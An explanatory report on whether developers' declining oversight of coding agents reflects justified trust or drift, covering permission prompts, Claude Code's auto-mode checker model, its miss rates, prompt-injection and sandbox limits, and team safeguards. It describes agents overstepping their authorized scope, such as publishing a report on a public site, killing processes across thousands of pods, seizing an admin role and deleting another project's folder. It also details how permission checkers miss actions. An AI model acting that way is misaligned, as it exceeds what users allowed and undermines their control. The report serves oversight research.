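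Other studies give further reasons for caution about comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent on those with no detectable AI use, so most of the decline is not specific to agents' code. Automated reviewers may also make some of the comments that people used to make. At the company with the output target, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than other work by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. People there evidently did not review AI-written code less carefully than other code, although they may have become less careful with both.

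Eye tracking can also measure reviewers' attention, without counting comments. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled some parts as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked at labeled code for longer, up to 60 percent longer for the more complex parts, and scanned it about as thoroughly as the rest. Yet 20 of the 32 said they had judged both kinds by the same criteria. A one-hour session cannot show habituation over months, but repeating the experiment with the same people could.

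### What the other evidence favors

Survey answers about high-stakes actions mostly favor justified trust. About three quarters of the people surveyed by Salerno and colleagues say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 82.2 percent are more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues require extra human review for high-risk changes. In the same survey, 53 percent give agents a high degree of autonomy in testing, compared with 39 percent in security and compliance.

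Users' behavior looks more like drift than justified trust. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and many users have saved rules for Python or Node that apply equally to a production database and a spreadsheet. Two results from Wu and colleagues' survey also suggest drift. Developers of safety-critical systems approve most types of action without close review more often than other developers do. Developers who give agents more autonomy in security work also approve all seven types of action this way more often, while autonomy in documentation work has no such association. But each of these findings describes a single point in time, so none shows that the same people used to check high-stakes actions more carefully.

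The evidence on whether people respond to an agent's reliability is mixed. Experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt agents more often, and the revert rate at the company with the output target stayed stable. Both findings favor justified trust. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, students refused fewer and fewer risky apps although the apps had not become safer, which favors drift.

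Becoming more cautious after bad news suggests that trust is justified. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who did so after reading horror stories, and Anthropic's decision to suspend internet access for its evaluations is another example. Saved rules that never expire suggest drift. A survey also found that people who know of incidents approve more actions without close review. This suggests drift only if they knew of the incidents before they formed the habit, which respondents were not asked.

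The most consistent evidence of drift comes from reviewers under time pressure. Interviewees admit that they approve requests without reading them when they are in a hurry, and silent approvals doubled at a company where each reviewer's load had doubled. However, these observations do not separate high-stakes actions from routine ones, and skipping a routine check under pressure may be reasonable.

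Justified trust can explain most of the decline in checking routine actions. Drift is the better explanation when people let dangerous commands through or leave broad permission rules in place where the agent can access real data. There is the least evidence on whether people become less careful with the same high-stakes action while the agent's error rate stays the same, which would best distinguish drift from justified trust.

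### Whether rules loosen after evidence or after deadlines

Barkett and colleagues propose a test for laboratories that build advanced AI. Researchers would collect successive versions of a laboratory's safety policies, record whether each revision made them stricter or looser, and compare the revision dates with those of safety incidents and competitors' moves. Revisions should follow new safety information if the laboratory is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalizing deviance.

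The timing of a revision is a better sign of drift than whether it tightens or loosens a rule. Barkett and colleagues expect a laboratory that is learning to qualify or strengthen its thresholds, but a laboratory that relaxed a rule after careful tests showed it was needlessly strict would also be learning.

A software team can apply the same test to its permission settings. For each change, it would record the date, what the agent could now do without a person's approval, and what had happened in the preceding weeks. Test results, a new model's measured error rate and near misses count as safety information, but release dates, output targets and a colleague's impressive demonstration do not. A new model's release is ambiguous because it may bring both better safety figures and pressure to keep up, so the team should ask whether anyone looked at the figures before changing the rule.

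Some rules will coincide with deadlines by chance. Suppose the shop's developers save 24 broad allow rules in a year, and a quarter of their permission prompts appear in the weeks before a release. If deadlines made no difference, about six of the rules should date from those weeks, and the probability of 12 or more would be about 0.7 percent, assuming that people save rules independently of one another. The baseline is the share of prompts because busy weeks produce more prompts and so more opportunities to click "don't ask again".

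The colleague's rule for Python would fail this test, because he saved it to stop the prompts and had learned nothing new about what the agent's scripts might do. But the rule became dangerous only when the agent gained access to live orders, and his settings didn't show that change. The team therefore also needs to record changes in the agent's access, such as a new password in the terminal, or it will miss cases where the risk grows while the rule stays the same.

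### The objection that drift is visible only in hindsight

A skeptic could say that people call a relaxed habit "drift" if it ends in disaster and "trust" if it doesn't. Barkett and colleagues concede part of this when they say that people cannot see normalization while it is happening to them.

The objection is valid for many accounts of accidents. After a failure, someone can nearly always find a shortcut that preceded it, but the same shortcut may have been harmless in many other places.

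Whether people loosened a standard, and whether they had evidence for doing so, depends on what they did and knew at the time, so drift is not only a matter of outcomes. In November, before the agent ran its first command, the shop developer already had a rule against using bypass mode on real data, a record of sessions without real data, and the password in her terminal. Her session departed from her own standard even though it ended well. If a team tested an agent thousands of times on a copy of its database, decided to accept a small remaining risk, and then suffered a loss through bad luck, the loss would not make that decision drift.

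The change at NASA was visible before the Challenger accident, since anyone who compared the O-ring damage in 1985 with the limit from 1984 could see that the limit had moved. Hindsight added only the knowledge that this joint would fail. A team that checks its own settings for drift can likewise find the rules that nobody has evidence for, even though it cannot tell which loose rule will cause harm.

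### A study that could settle the question

Existing studies each have part of what is needed to tell drift from justified trust. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers through 28 months of records, but those records did not cover permissions. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, but each tester saw only one. *Habituation at the Gate* followed the same people over time but had no measure of how good the code was.

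A better study might follow 400 developers in 40 teams for a year. It would log their permission modes, saved rules and answers to permission prompts, and the systems and credentials their agents could reach. Once a month, each developer who still saw prompts would get one with its real text replaced by a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment. Half of these commands would appear to affect a test database and half a production database. Detecting a fall in refusals from 17 to 5 percent takes just over 100 planted commands in each period, so 200 a month for each kind of database would be enough. For developers who auto-approve everything, the study would still record which other protections remained.

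The researchers would also need an independent measure of the agents' reliability. They could have each version in use repeat typical tasks on copies of the teams' systems and count the harmful actions it attempted. They would need about 47,000 runs of each version to distinguish a rate of 1 in 2,000 runs from 1 in 1,000, so they might count smaller oversteps instead, if those predict serious ones. They could also trace serious faults back to the checks they had passed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes such a method, proposed by Chan and colleagues, which compares how often faults occur and how long they go unnoticed at each level of severity.

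Half of the teams, chosen at random, would receive the reliability figures every month. If their trust is justified, these teams should tighten their settings after bad months more than the other teams do, and relax them after good ones. All teams would submit their release dates in advance, so that nobody could decide afterwards which weeks had been busy.

If their trust is justified, people should stop reading commands for the test database but keep refusing dangerous ones aimed at production. Under drift, they would approve more of those dangerous commands as the months passed, especially before releases, even though the agents had become no safer. The study would also measure everything in the break-even rule except the size of the possible loss, which each team could estimate. Researchers could then work out which abandoned checks had been worth keeping.

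Planted commands could distort the result, because a developer who catches one may be more alert for weeks. This effect should be small at roughly one planted command per thousand prompts, and researchers could measure it with a comparison group that sees planted commands only in the first and last months. People who agree to a year of logging may also be more careful than average. If even they became less careful with production commands while the agents' error rates stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of drift.

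## What slows or reverses the drift

Teams already using coding agents can't wait a year for the results of such a study, but they can interrupt the steps by which practice loosens: people stop reading prompts, save rules that outlast the task, copy each other's settings and hear little about near misses. Vendors have changed their products to address the first two steps, and researchers have tried better prompts on small groups of people. Most measures a team can take come from aviation and other industries and remain largely untested with coding agents.

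### A second model in place of the person

Because users' attention fades, auto mode does not rely on them to review each action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the user's own deny, ask and narrow allow rules, then allows reading and most edits within the project folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the checker, a second model.

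The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the checker to a bad decision. It left out the output because it may include planted instructions from a file or web page. Without the output, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

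The decision has two stages. In the first, the checker gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, this stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. If the first stage blocks an action, the checker reasons about it before making a final decision. The second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the 95 percent interval for that miss rate is about 9 to 30 percent.

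In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For instance, it counted "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

Auto mode also stops some saved rules from outliving their tasks. It sets aside broad rules for interpreters, such as the colleague's July rule for Python, as well as rules that allow blanket shell access, package managers' run commands, or starting further agents. A narrow rule such as the one for `npm test` stays in force, though Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that such a rule can still let a destructive argument through. The `classifyAllShell` setting sends every shell command to the checker, which makes each command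 slower.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent gets a notice and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval until the user approves the action in the prompt. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. If nobody is there to answer, the action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

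Anthropic describes three actions the checker stopped inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of containers. A third had been asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

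### How far the harm figures go

Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

These are shares of flagged sessions. The chance of harm in an ordinary session also depends on how often each kind of session is flagged, which Anthropic does not report. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often because they run longer and contain more actions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, then 100,000 manual sessions would include about 6.3 with serious harm, and 100,000 auto mode sessions about 7.2. The ranking reverses once auto mode sessions are flagged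 more than about 2.6 times as often. If both kinds are flagged equally often, Anthropic's reading holds, although the comparison still has the problem that users chose their own modes.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable outside test results. It tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. Claude Code's checker also blocked 37 percent of the permitted actions, so it barely distinguished them from the ones that exceeded the scope.

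The test was harsh because many requests were deliberately vague. One asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The agent tried to delete someone else's, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known those rules, although a cautious one might have asked for clarification.

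Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and false blocks fell too. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. A stronger checking model had brought no comparable gain. Writing the sentence takes a developer half a minute per task, but the researchers wrote theirs from the answer key, and a developer in a hurry will leave things out.

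### A model's judgment or a sandbox

On the day Anthropic released auto mode, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are unpredictable by nature. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections the same way every time. One of his reasons was that auto mode lets an agent install the packages a project already lists. A listed package can turn malicious, as an attack through LiteLLM had shown that same morning.

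By August, Willison had come to agree with Anthropic that auto mode was better than asking people to approve things constantly, but he wanted independent confirmation of the security results. He imagined a package whose instructions tell the agent to run a program that downloads "model files" before running the tests. The program also steals whatever it can find, and he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026 and hoped to be wrong. He has since worked on external sandboxes, which confine the code the agent runs but not the agent itself.

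*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* raises a more general objection: if an attacker can manipulate the agent, the same trick may work on the model that guards it. Anthropic's answer is that the checker never receives the text that would contain the trick. The results so far support this. In the Trajectory Labs tests, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's equivalent. But the 720 attacks were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario tend to end the same way, the rule of three should be applied to 72 rather than 720, and attacks could still succeed in up to about 4 percent of such scenarios.

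Anthropic objects that sandboxes take too much upkeep, which fairly describes why people turn them off. That is a weaker argument for relying on a model to check the agent's actions instead, because Claude Code lets users run both at once and they catch different failures. A sandbox with no access to the production server prevents a migration there even if the user and the model both misread the command. The model can sometimes tell whether the user wanted a file in the project folder deleted, which a sandbox cannot.

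A simple sandbox would not have worked for the shop developer's task in November, because she needed the agent to look at live orders. A read-only database account would have served her better than either protection, because the database would have rejected any deletion the agent tried. Setting up such an account might take an hour. It would not have stopped a leak of customer data, so she would still want to limit the agent's network access.

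### Whether the new default repairs the standard

Claude Code's new default took effect on August 14, 2026, for Pro, Max and Team plans, and version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

There is a good case that the new default repaired a broken standard. Officially a person approved each action, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with no checks. A rule that so many people ignore gives little protection, and it gets them used to ignoring rules. The new default puts a check back into ordinary work. Anthropic tested for months before introducing it, as a company that is learning would, and the testing included the study in which 1,053 testers missed most dangerous commands.

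One objection to calling the new default learning is that Anthropic has a stake in it. Barkett and colleagues argue that deviance can become normal, even if everyone acts in good faith, when whoever defines the safety standard has a stake in its content. Anthropic sets the default, builds the checker, commissioned or ran most of the tests and sells the longer uninterrupted work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Reviewing a change first does not rule out normalization of deviance, since NASA also held a review before every change in what it accepted.

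The two cases differ in whether protection fell. When NASA accepted erosion, it did nothing to replace the safety margin it had lost. Anthropic replaced a check that had mostly stopped working with one that catches more, at least for people who were clicking through prompts. Anthropic admits that someone who read every command may be worse off, and it still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The new default therefore seems to restore protection for routine work, but for production work the old standard remains only as advice, and following it depends on people remembering to change modes at the right moment.

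The change also does least for the people who had drifted furthest. The bypass flag overrides the default, so the shop developer, who types it every time, would notice no difference. A user who has saved another starting mode is asked once whether to switch and can decline. But Claude Code does block one way bad habits could spread, because a repository's shared settings cannot start anyone's session in bypass mode or auto mode, although a teammate can still copy the flag.

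### How trust can drift toward the checker

A developer who never sees a harmful result in auto mode has another clean streak, with the same limits as the first. The checker also reassures people because they can watch it work. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included a block, and Vorwerck calls this evidence that the checker is doing real work. The figure shows that the checker blocks some commands but, like an approval rate, doesn't measure how many dangerous ones went through.

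Users can also loosen the checker. In its instructions, Anthropic suggests adding an exception when the checker keeps flagging a routine action, and after several blocks Claude Code may offer to draft a list of trusted services from the user's recent sessions. Much of this is sensible, since the checker starts out trusting only the current project and its repository. But users are making this choice just after an interruption has annoyed them, as the colleague was when he saved his Python rule, and they know a setting will stop it. In most sessions the only reason they see is the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier", which gives them little basis for deciding whether to add an exception.

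Someone who writes their own list of blocked actions and forgets to include the entry `"$defaults"` discards every built-in rule in that list, including those against force-pushes and production deployments. A developer's exception can also override one of the organization's ordinary blocks. Administrators can prevent this by putting deny rules in centrally managed settings, where neither the checker nor the user can override them.

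The vendor's own rules have also changed. In March, auto mode blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch because they bypass review by a colleague. Version 2.1.203 began to allow routine ones, and version 2.1.211 allowed pushes to the main branch in general, while still checking their content. Over the same months Anthropic added dozens of new blocks, including on reading the host machine's credentials and disabling security tests. The list as a whole became stricter, so this one relaxed rule does not prove drift. But the documentation gives no reason for the change. Anthropic may have learned that such pushes did no harm, or it may have responded to users' complaints about the blocks, in which case the rule changed for the same reason that people save broad permissions.

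Some users go back to manual checks for certain tasks. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving actions when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him. Both are customers Anthropic chose to feature, and their habits are a few months old. Asking them again in a year would better show whether the habits last.

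### Better questions for people who still approve

Prompts will not disappear, because some people prefer Manual mode and others write ask rules for actions they want to see. Three studies from 2026 tried to improve what happens when a prompt appears.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that replaces the "always allow" button with narrower permissions. ConLeash sits between an agent and its outside tools and describes each request by where it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. For example, a user can allow file searches in one folder instead of allowing all file searches. Later requests within that boundary run without a prompt, and requests outside it trigger a new one.

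Sixteen people tried ConLeash on tasks with files, a terminal and messages. Before the study, 13 of them had said they use "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3 percent with ordinary buttons, and every lasting permission they gave through ConLeash had a limit. This addresses the step in which a shortcut becomes a setting, since people can stop the prompts without allowing everything.

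Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 requests that went beyond what the user had approved earlier, while auto mode caught 6. The design of the comparison favors ConLeash, because ConLeash's own definition of a boundary determined which requests counted, and many of the crossings were probably harmless. In one that was not obviously harmless, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it. ConLeash needs 4.69 seconds of model time to interpret each request unless it has prepared the answer beforehand. It also cannot express a permission that expires, such as "allow for today", so even a narrow permission lasts until somebody removes it.

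Another problem is that an approval prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows. The researchers built a prompt that repeats the user's original restriction and states in one sentence where the file's contents came from.

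Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

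Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the final step, from the log to the stated consequence, is less certain. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The tasks were office work, and half the commands were dangerous, a much higher share than people see in practice. Hossain and colleagues also found that people took 17 seconds longer with the better prompt than with the short one. At a hundred prompts a day, that adds 28 minutes, or about $47 of a developer's time at $100 an hour. A team could accept that delay for production migrations but not for test runs.

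The third study gives a reason for caution about rules that people write for themselves. Yan compared three arrangements among 113 people supervising the same simulated assistant. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of its oversteps, while those who first wrote a rule for each kind of action (allow, ask or never) blocked about 40 percent. The adjusted difference was 20.1 points, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.1.

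The written rules mostly failed because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Of the 148 oversteps that went through, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 oversteps without anyone having to pay attention. Writing a policy may have made people feel protected, although the study cannot show this. Its design is also flawed because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules.

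In Yan's remaining group, a model approved the actions it considered safe and passed the rest to people, who saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They still blocked only 53.9 percent of the oversteps. This counts against the idea that people will judge well if they see fewer, more doubtful requests, although an eleven-minute session is too short for much habituation in any group. For coding agents, the most useful lesson is probably to write a few firm refusals when no deadline is near, such as a deny rule for the command that runs production migrations. Someone must then lift the rule when a real migration is due.

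### What teams can borrow

Settings on one person's machine don't address how habits spread between people or why bad news goes unreported. Ideas for addressing these problems usually come from research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and found that people there treated small failures as signs of larger ones. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The carrier's airborne planes were sent to land bases until the crew found the tool, and his superiors commended him for reporting the loss.

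The evidence is weaker than such stories suggest. The researchers picked organizations with good records, so they could not show that organizations with bad records lacked the same habits. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a string of near accidents in the US nuclear weapons program, whose record looked excellent from outside, and argued that the program often failed to learn from them. A carrier also has a crew of thousands and can stop work for a lost tool.

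Mitchell and colleagues list many measures organizations could use to supervise AI agents, including rotation, planted errors and audits. They base these proposals on research in other fields and do not test them with coding agents.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permissions | A shortcut becomes permanent | Phone and cloud software |
| Reviewer rotation | Attention fades | Experiments with warnings and automation |
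| Audits of long approval streaks | Nobody notices that checking has stopped | A proposal from research on code review |
| Planted test prompts | Attention fades without any feedback | Airport security; used with coding agents only to measure |
| Pooled near-miss reports | A clean record reassures each person | Aviation |
| A written case for wider access | Access grows without a decision | NASA, which also shows how it fails |

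**Expiring permissions** would have ended the colleague's Python rule before October. Android phones already withdraw permissions from apps left unused for months, and cloud providers issue credentials that expire within hours. A team could clear its saved rules on the first of each month, but the prompts would then return, and people may approve them by reflex and save the same rules again. Expiring credentials avoid this problem. If the production password had expired the evening the shop developer fixed the discount codes, no later session could have used it.

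Rotation gives the job of approving risky actions to a different person each day or week. The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues found that rest restores some attention. A newcomer also has no stake in the settings the team is used to, but they know less about the order database and have to stop other work to answer requests. Mitchell and colleagues add that the approver should not benefit from the approval, which is hard to arrange in a team of four.

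The study of 400 code reviewers, whose approvals rose with experience, also proposed audits in which a colleague rechecks a sample of commands from someone who has approved everything for weeks. A random sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If 1 approval in 1,000 was for a dangerous command, a random sample of 50 has only a 5 percent chance of including one. If the auditor instead samples 50 commands that touched production, and 1 in 20 of those was dangerous, the chance rises to 92 percent. Auditing requires logs, which few developers say they keep. It is also a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Developers who know that long streaks trigger audits can avoid them by occasionally refusing a harmless command.

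A team can test developers' attention directly by planting prompts that they should catch. Airport scanners similarly insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then show the screener whether he or she caught it. Anthropic used planted commands to measure how often people miss them, but nobody has shown that regular planting makes developers more careful. Missing one would at least show people their mistake, which ordinary prompts almost never do. A team can also use the same commands to test a checker. The danger is that someone mistakes a real deletion for another test. Colleagues may also resent being tricked, so a team should agree to the practice first.

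### Reports of near misses and written cases

Aviation offers the best model for sharing near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to provide one. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, except after accidents and crimes.

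Software teams could collect part of this material automatically. Claude Code can send the exact text of each action that the checker blocks to the team's own program, so the team could notice when three developers each lose an afternoon to the same misunderstanding. This record will not include commands that the checker wrongly allowed, so someone has to write a short report of each one. People will do so only if it cannot count against them, and someone must have time to read the reports. Voluntary reports also cannot give a failure rate, in aviation or anywhere else, because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

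The last measure, which applies before anything goes wrong, is a written case for giving an agent more access. It states what access the agent needs, for how long, what evidence suggests that this is safe, and what would end the arrangement. Paperwork alone does not prevent drift. NASA's O-ring waivers were signed, written cases, but each took the previous flight's damage as its starting point. A useful case has to go back to the original rule, and someone outside the project should be able to refuse it. This takes time, and people will avoid the procedure if a harmless prototype needs it too, so a team should require it only for access to production data, customer records or money.

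The shop developer could have written one sentence: "The agent may read the orders table through a read-only account until Friday, to find out why discount codes fail." If she had pasted it into her request, the checker would also have had the limits that were missing in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Claude Code can lose a limit stated in conversation when it shortens a long session, so the account itself has to enforce read-only access. The sentence would have taken two minutes to write, and while writing it she might have noticed that the task did not require permission to change anything.
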